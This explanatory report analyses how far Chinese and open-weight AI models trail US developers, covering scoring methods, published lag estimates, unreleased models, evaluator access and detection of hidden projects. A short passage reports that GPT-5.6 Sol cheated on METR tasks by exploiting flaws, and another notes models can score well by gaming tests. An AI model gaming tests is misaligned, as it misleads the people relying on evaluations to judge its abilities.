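A plain average of test scores is a poor measure of a model's ability because it depends on which tests the model took. Scoring 40% on a very hard test can be more impressive than scoring 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question is rated as hard if only the strongest test-takers get it right, and answering many such questions correctly raises a test-taker's estimated ability.

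CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats AI models as the test-takers and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, the one-parameter model:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, however hard the task is. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

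CAISI publishes the abilities on a stretched scale, on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

(A later CAISI report equates 400 points with a tenfold increase, which would make the factor about 14. The tripling is a rounded figure.) The effect on success rates depends on how hard the task is:

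| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

If a benchmark had equal numbers of these three kinds of task, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 would average 83%. Those averages differ only about fivefold in odds, so raw scores understate the gap on a single task. CAISI's results are similar. On its hacking challenges, where the gap was widest, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro 32%, also about a fivefold difference in odds.

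The bottom row of the table shows why easy tests are uninformative. All four models that CAISI compared scored between 90% and 100% on its three mathematics benchmarks. The row also shows that a gap in percentages can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the Chinese deficit on LiveBench fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek's September release. Some of that fall may have occurred only because the test had become easier for all models.

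The one-parameter model also assumes that a stronger model has better odds on every task, and V4 Pro's results don't fit this well. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or came within five percentage points of it on six of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's comparison. It trailed by 14 to 17 percentage points on the other three, which cover hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting software in another programming language. V4 Pro's overall score is about 200 points below that of Opus 4.6, but this gap averages similar results on most tests with much worse results on a few.

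### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, rests on a similar idea but uses whole benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A steep benchmark goes from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a small range of capability, so it separates models well within that range but hardly at all outside it. Epoch links benchmarks that overlap in difficulty, so it can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both.

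CAISI runs its own tests under controlled conditions. Epoch AI runs tests too, but it also collects scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports, which lets it cover far more models at little cost. Developers, however, may report only their favorable scores. Epoch reduces this problem by including its own tests and outside leaderboards, which publish unfavorable results too, and by requiring at least four benchmarks for each model.

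Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It also compares the index with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

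### From a score to a lag in months

To turn a score into a lag, an analyst lists the models that set new records, finds where the follower's score falls among them, and counts the months back to that point. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match and on the date the count starts from.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In a table published by Epoch AI, it scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), above GPT-5 at 150.0 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5.

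| Count from | Starting date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The release of GPT-5, which K2.6 outscored | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| The release of Gemini 3 Pro, which outscored K2.6 | 18 November 2025 | 5.1 months |
| The release of Claude Opus 4.6, if K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's December models | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

K2.6's score is the same in every row. The scores are uncertain enough to make the last row's rule reasonable, even if it seems generous. K2.6's interval, 148.4 to 159.3, covers the scores of all the models in the table.

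Epoch looks for the most recent date on which the best model was not significantly better than the best open-weight one. To test this, it draws random samples from its benchmark scores, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the whole index for each sample. Epoch counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Each comparison uses two scores from the same recalculation, so errors that affect both tend to cancel.

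Epoch repeated this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was eight points, which gives another estimate of about seven months at 14 points a year.

CAISI's estimate of eight months comes from a simpler comparison. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Epoch's published scores suggest that GPT-5 had the highest score until Gemini 3 Pro appeared. If so, counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release would give a lag of only five months. That would remove most of the disagreement with Epoch's estimate of four months, without any change in the test results.

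The better rule depends on the question. To find how long a new American capability stays exclusive, it is better to count from the release of the first model that had it. Epoch's rule counts from the last date when the best American model was no better than today's best open-weight model, so it gives a shorter time.

### The 2026 estimates

Other groups have used different tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models for the research firm SemiAnalysis on the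 long coding, research and office tasks that people now give to AI agents. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more results from the autumn.

| Date | Estimate by | Tests | How the lag is defined | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek, for V4 | Not specified | The company's own statement | 3–6 |
| May | CAISI, for V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five domains | Time since the release of a similar American model | About 8 |
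| May | Epoch AI, for the best open-weight models | ECI | Time since the best model was not significantly better | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| About May | A comparison of open and closed models | 9 public and 8 private benchmarks | Time between the first closed model and the first open one to reach a score | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| June | yaroslavvb, for GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | Time since the first closed model with at least the same score | 3.4 |
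| July | CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks; a separate cyber scale | Time since the release of a similar American model | About 6 overall, 4 for cyber |
| July | AISI, for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | Time since the release of a similar closed model | 4–7 |
| August | Cloutier and colleagues, for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Four benchmarks for AI agents | Time taken to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 |
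| September | Epoch AI, for open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Not specified | About 7 |
| October | Epoch AI, for GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | Time since the closed frontier had the same score | 6–7 |

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar results because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Leaving non-Chinese open models out of the 17-benchmark comparison barely changed its results for the period since mid-2024.

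The table omits the nine months that Tom's Hardware reported in late November because that figure is a projection of how far Chinese models may fall behind, not a measurement. All the estimates based on release dates somewhat understate how far behind Chinese developers are, because American companies wait longer to release their models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs.

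The estimates also differ on the trend. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since shrunk to four to seven months. Cloutier and colleagues think open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI, but they base this trend on three eras whose starting points they chose themselves.

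### What the tests cover

GLM-5.2's lag in the table ranges from 3.4 to almost 7 months. Since the model is the same, the range must come from differences in the tests and the matching rules.

Results disagree partly because the tests cover different subjects. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was relatively weak at hacking. CAISI found that it narrowly beat the three-month-old GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark but lost to Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old, on both hacking benchmarks.

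Even within hacking, results depend on the test. AISI gave models 70 tasks that test particular skills, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

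GLM-5.3 is a clearer example of the same problem. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that test alone, its lag would be zero, while Epoch AI's cyber index puts the lag at six to seven months. The index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that most of them measure how well a model can build an attack that exploits a flaw. The results can differ because a model can be good at finding flaws and still be months behind at exploiting them.

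### Public and private questions

Developers can't easily train on held-out questions. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

That comparison used the same method for both kinds of benchmark, so the method can't explain why the lags differ. For each benchmark, the analysts set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after a closed model an open model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them 4.3 months later.

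CAISI's results for V4 Pro show a similar pattern. On the two held-out benchmarks among CAISI's nine, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 percentage points, compared with one point on the public GPQA science questions. But it also trailed by 14 points on the hacking challenges, which are public, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the gaps. DeepSeek did have less reason to prepare for those challenges, because it had not included them in its own report.

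Some of the difference may also come from flaws in the private tests. All three reasoning benchmarks in the 17-benchmark comparison were private, so open models may have done badly on them because they are weak at reasoning. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and hosting mistakes can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to some FrontierMath problems, and companies may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them to closed models. Such access would help closed models and make the lag look longer.

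Still, private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. A developer can raise its score on a public test by building training exercises that resemble it, and those gains may not carry over to other work. For this reason, Epoch, which relies heavily on public scores, says its four-month estimate may be too short. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

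Developers also choose which results to publish. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. DeepSeek itself acknowledged trailing by three to six months, a larger gap than its benchmarks suggested. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6.

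### Can CAISI be trusted?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, which seems to show a widening gap, with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap has stayed fairly steady. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun the private software test to check it.

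CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out selecting benchmarks based on those results, but the set could still have suited American models from the start.

Other evidence suggests that bias is not the main reason for the long lags CAISI reports. The abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro did badly belongs to the private ARC Prize Foundation. AISI, which works for a different government and has its own tasks, matched GLM-5.2's hacking skills to the same American model as CAISI did. Cloutier and colleagues also found a six-month lag for GLM-5.2, measured against GPT-5.2. And CAISI reported a shorter lag in July than in May, which would be surprising if it were determined to show China falling behind.

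The Artificial Analysis index relies on well-known benchmarks such as GPQA, which developers have had plenty of time to prepare for, so it isn't neutral either.

### Getting a model to do its best

The table's estimates also depend on elicitation, and the number of tokens a model can use on each task may matter a great deal. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks. When testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. Horizons on these tasks have been doubling every 5.7 months, so the increase equals about ten months of progress. Some of the gain may have come from trying again, since the testers reran only the tasks the model had failed.

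Smaller choices about how to run a test also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies, so CAISI used the prompt. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on servers it rented and reproduced some of the developers' published scores, to check that it had set the models up correctly. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, it switched off the outer layer of safeguards on GPT-5.5 and the strongest Anthropic models, because refusals would have lowered their scores. It therefore measured more capability than an ordinary customer can get from those models.

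The lag between open and closed models depends less on these choices than a score does, because a better set-up usually helps both. AISI normally allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it allowed 50 million per task and used a larger set of tasks, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

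### When a score is a lower bound

A low score may only reflect a poor prompt or too small a budget, so a score is usually a lower bound on ability. But a lag estimated from the difference between two scores can be wrong in either direction. It will be too short if testers underestimate the American model by more than the Chinese one, and too long if the reverse is true.

Scores can also be too high. Training on similar questions can raise a model's score, and so can luck. The first model to pass a threshold has often had an unusually good run. Tests may also be easier than real tasks. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. A model can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

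METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can matter. METR calculated time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the model, depending only on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gives the shortest horizon, and counting them as successes gives the longest.

By Epoch's rough conversion of five ECI points per doubling, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 23 points, or more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. An ordinary error bar leaves out this uncertainty because it shows only how much a result might change with a different sample of tasks under the same scoring rule. More tasks would narrow the interval around each of METR's three values but would not bring the values closer together. The safest lower bound is 11.3 hours, but it may be far too low, because a model that cheated on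 a task might also have been able to do it properly.

CAISI's error bars are similarly incomplete, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of matching rule. Its interval for V4 Pro is ±28 points. If GPT-5 scored about the same as V4 Pro, the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, ±28 points is about two weeks in either direction, while a different matching rule could change the lag by three months.

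### Does a single capability number mean anything?

Epoch acknowledges that its capability scale is arbitrary and that an absolute score, such as 151.6, is meaningless. It claims only that differences between scores are comparable, so a ten-point gain is in theory equally impressive anywhere on the scale. On CAISI's scale, a difference between scores corresponds to a specific ratio of odds, but only to the extent that the one-parameter model fits.

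This objection doesn't affect most of the lags in the table, because they depend on the order of the models and not on the distances between them. Stretching the scale leaves Kimi K2.6 between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the release dates don't change. The objection does count against converting eight points into seven months, and against concluding that a gap is widening because two lines on a chart are moving apart.

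Ranking the models is harder, because the order depends on how much weight each subject gets. V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics but well behind it in hacking. CAISI weights its five domains equally, which is a judgment call. Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are more useful to anyone concerned about one of those subjects. But people deciding whether American developers can safely slow down need to know how well Chinese models can speed up AI research itself, and none of the lags in the table measures that separately.

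## What can outsiders infer about models a developer has not released?

The lags in the previous section all come from released models. A company that trains models continuously almost always has a newer one in-house, so outsiders can assume it exists and estimate only how much better it is. The simplest estimate is the time companies usually wait before releasing a model, multiplied by the rate at which their models improve. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year on its index, a two-month delay means a gap of about two points, and a seven-month delay means about eight.

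### How long companies have kept models to themselves

Outsiders usually learn about a release delay only after it has ended. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders give figures for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview. Several more cases come from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists the unreleased models METR found there, using the codenames Anthropic gave METR.

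| Model | The clock starts at | The clock stops at | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Earliest known date of Q*, the research behind it, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First use inside the company | Publication of test results | About 1 month |
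| "Unreleased 2022" (Anthropic) | 2022 | METR's report, November 2026 | About 4 years, with no release |
| Models 2, 3 and 4 (Anthropic) | End of training, between July and October 2026 | METR's report, November 2026 | Up to 4 months, with no release yet |
| The model OpenAI shelved in 2026 | Not public | News of the cancelled release, September 2026 | Unknown |

Averaging these delays would be misleading because they start and end at different stages of development. GPT-4's seven months began at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. OpenAI still had to refine and test the model, so part of that time was ordinary work. The delay for o1 starts at an even earlier stage, when the research had not yet produced a finished product. The delay for Mythos Preview ends when the test results were published, because Anthropic did not plan to release the model.

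Even a chief executive's statement can leave the delay between a model's training and its release unclear. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained "Sonnet" 9 to 12 months earlier. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were then on the market, one released seven months earlier and the other three. Anthropic therefore released the model two to five months after training it if he meant the older version, and six to nine months after if he meant the newer one.

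The known cases are also a biased sample, which makes the typical delay look longer than it is. People remember GPT-4 and o1 because the models were important and the delays were long, while nobody keeps a list of models released a few weeks after training.

Models that are still secret make the average delay before release look shorter than it is. Suppose a company finishes one model a month for a year, releases half of them after two months and holds the other half for 18 months. At the end of the year, every model that outsiders have seen took two months to appear, but the average for all twelve will be ten months. Outsiders can correct for this only if someone tells them what the company still holds, as METR did for Anthropic.

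The table also has no Chinese models, so it can't show whether DeepSeek or Moonshot holds models back for a week or half a year. An estimate of the lag between the two countries needs the release delay for each.

### What is inside information worth?

In the Redwood essay, Buck compared learning now everything he would otherwise know in n months with taking a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic and learning what its employees know. He asked how large n would have to be for the two to be equally useful to someone who wants AI to go well. His median answer in May 2026 was 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave similar answers, although he would like someone to run a proper survey.

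Buck and Anders reach this figure by considering three kinds of inside information:

- Safety work is the most valuable kind. For example, the public knows very little about how companies train a model's character, or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning.
- Early knowledge of capabilities matters less. It was worth a lot for GPT-4 and o1, but the essay argues that companies now tend to release models soon after they finish training and testing them.
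- Algorithms come last. Open-weight models are not far behind, which suggests that the leading companies have few large secrets. The essay concedes that this argument is weaker than it looks, because distillation lets open models catch up in ability without matching the algorithms.

Employees don't learn everything, either. Like outsiders, they have to wait for news of other companies, and their own employer keeps some things from them. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive.

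He says he is not very sure of the result. Insiders have been wrong about their own products, as when the success of ChatGPT surprised the people who built it. A month is also an inconsistent unit, because more happens in a month when progress speeds up. Buck is an unusual outsider, since he talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours. Inside information would be worth more than 2.5 months to someone who relies on newspapers.

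In December 2026, ChinaTalk added two months to its estimate of the American lead. That is close to Buck's 2.5, but mostly by coincidence, because ChinaTalk's figure covers only the extra delay before American releases, while Buck's mostly reflects the value of knowing about safety work. Both are personal judgments given without an uncertainty range. Two months is a reasonable central guess for how much to add to the lag, but the cases in the table would fit anything from zero to about six months.

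### Will the delay shrink or grow?

Buck and Anders expect competition to shorten the delay before release at first. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 for seven months because no other developer was close. A company with several rivals just behind it loses customers by waiting.

They expect the reverse if AI begins to automate AI research. A company whose models speed up its own work could gain a large enough lead that it no longer needs to release its best model. It could keep that model for research and sell a weaker one. Regulation may have a similar effect. ChinaTalk thinks American rules are moving towards longer safety testing before release.

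A given delay also hides more progress when progress is faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a delay of almost six months used to.

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this change. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models made that explanation untenable. According to him, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They are among the field's best-connected outsiders, so their surprise suggests that inside information has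 become more valuable since May. But they could have learned some of this information from Anthropic's public documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, where the company had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff also told METR that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. This is weak evidence of a jump in ability, because people are bad at judging how much a tool helps them.

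On balance, the events of 2026 suggest that the gap between released and unreleased models is growing. Anthropic had three finished models it had not released, and OpenAI cancelled a launch. But this evidence comes from only two companies, and the newest of Anthropic's three models had only just finished training.

### What companies now disclose

Developers publish *system cards*, documents that describe a model and its test results. A card normally comes out with the model, so outsiders learn nothing from it about the company's unreleased models. Mythos Preview was an exception. Anthropic published its test results without releasing the model, so outsiders could infer a minimum level for the company's capability.

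*Risk reports* cover a company's models as a group, including some that only its staff can use, but they can be out of date when they appear. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report of February 2026 applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it left out Mythos Preview. METR also judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

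The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR had also read a private version of the August report. The commentator Brinsa compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which an outside forecaster would have needed.

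According to Buck and Anders, a California law called SB 53 requires companies to report every three months on the risks from models they use internally. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so they inform state officials more than other outsiders, who can't easily check how fully companies comply. A risk report also need not reveal when a company finished a model or how the model compares with a rival's.

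### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders learn more when an independent evaluator has access to a developer's internal models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that any company could leave without the public finding out, and that companies could redact their own information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, because it depends on good relations with them. So the report helps outsiders judge the risk from internal models in general, but it can't show which company was ahead.

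In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The two companies have kept this promise to different degrees.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which does other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group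 of evaluators object to such ties in an open letter.

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which began before the September promise and was separate from it, shows how much redactions can matter. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

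An outsider therefore has to treat the finding as expert testimony. It deserves considerable weight because METR saw the data and takes no payment for its evaluations. But METR's researchers disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and readers can't work out who was right.

OpenAI's programme is newer and more limited. On 16 November, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to some unreleased models. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm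 something. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Both articles conclude that this is less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

The first OpenAI assessments will examine whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch it, but may reveal little about how capable the models are.

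All this access is voluntary. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together.

These arrangements also cover only American companies, so as evaluators find more unreleased American models, the measured American lead will grow while unreleased Chinese models remain uncounted. An analyst who counts Anthropic's internal models should also allow for Chinese models that outsiders have not seen.

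### Detecting hidden projects

In the cases so far, outsiders knew who the developer was and lacked information only about its latest models. A project whose existence is secret, such as a covert government programme, is harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discuss how to detect such projects when enforcing international AI agreements. Most of the methods they describe have precedents in arms control or law enforcement but no track record in AI.

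**Power use** can reveal a large training run. The cluster behind GPT-4.5 would have needed 55 to 138 megawatts, by the estimate given earlier. Research is much harder to spot. Scher cites a finding that developing about half of the new algorithms in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s need about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in any electricity data. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to reach the frontier eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to detect.

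Tracking chips is probably more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect this because the supply chain for chips is narrow. Financial records can also show chip rentals and hiring. But an order for chips shows only that someone may be able to train a large model, not whether the training succeeded.

**Staff movements** are informative because few people can do frontier development. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. If several of them left their jobs at once and stopped publishing, colleagues would notice. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov similarly noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The same clue is weaker in AI because the leading companies already keep much of their research private, and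 it will weaken further as AI systems take over work from human researchers.

**Economic effects** would probably appear late. A hidden project has no customers, so outsiders would have to notice that some organisation was improving its products or research faster than its known staff and chips could explain. Anthropic's case suggests this would be difficult, since METR needed internal data to be confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration.

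**Human sources** can reveal what a project is for and how well it is going. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Money can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a right to interview staff, but no such right exists for AI. Outsiders therefore depend on people who choose to talk, and some of them will be mistaken or have reasons to exaggerate.

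### When finding nothing is evidence

If an analyst checks all these sources for a year and finds no sign of a hidden project, how much should that lower the probability that one exists?

The numbers in this example are invented. The analyst starts with a 10% probability that a rival government has a secret frontier project. If it does, the chance of a year without any sign is 30%. If it does not, the chance is 95%, because false rumours would produce an apparent sign in the remaining 5% of cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a silent year is

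(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.885 ≈ 3.4%

So the silence cuts the probability by about two-thirds. The result depends heavily on the 30%, which is the number the analyst knows least about, and hardly at all on the 95%. Replacing the 95% with 99% would give 3.3%.

One way to estimate the chance that outsiders would see no sign of a project within a year is to count the people who could reveal it. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in that time, and there are no other clues, the chance is 0.99 raised to the number of people.

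| People who could give the project away | Chance of silence if it exists | Probability that it exists after a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 120 | 30% | 3.4% |
| 30 | 74% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 9.6% |

Silence is therefore good evidence against a large project but almost no evidence against a very small one. The table probably overstates this evidence, because people on the same project are not independent. They work under the same security rules, and good rules make all of them less likely to talk.

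The analyst also has to ask what evidence would reach them personally. An intelligence agency might discover the project and say nothing, so someone who relies on newspapers is more likely than the agency to hear nothing even if the project exists. If they hear nothing, they should lower their estimate of the chance that it exists by less than the agency would if it found nothing.

A second silent year adds less than the first because a project that has already stayed silent for a year, if it exists, is more likely to be well guarded. Suppose the analyst's 30% chance of silence is an average of two equally likely cases: a leaky project with a 5% chance of staying silent each year, and a well-guarded one with a 55% chance. The first silent year still lowers the probability that the project exists to 3.4%, but the second lowers it only to 1.8%. If the 30% chance applied independently each year,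 two silent years would lower it to 1.1%.

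## How can conflicting signals be combined into one probability?

By July 2026, outsiders had three very different figures for how far DeepSeek trailed the best American developers. CAISI's tests put its V4 Pro model about eight months behind. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that the company was 12 to 18 months behind and had about a twentieth of its American rivals' computing power, according to minutes quoted in EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha*. That compute ratio gives a third figure. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier conversion from compute to months, the lag is

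12 × ln(20) / ln(15) ≈ 13 months.

The average of 8, 13 and 15 (the middle of Liang's range) is 12 months, but it means little because the three figures measure different things.

### Making the figures comparable

Suppose the analyst wants DeepSeek's lag in developer capability.

CAISI compared only publicly released models, so the analyst has to allow for unreleased ones. DeepSeek probably holds little back, since Liang told the same investors that it was likely to keep its most advanced models open, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. American companies hold models back for longer. Adding ChinaTalk's guess of two extra months raises the test-based estimate from 8 months to 10.

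The 13-month lag estimated from compute leaves out distillation. If distillation helps as much as having four times as many chips, as 80,000 Hours suggests, the compute disadvantage shrinks from 20x to 5x and the lag to about 7 months.

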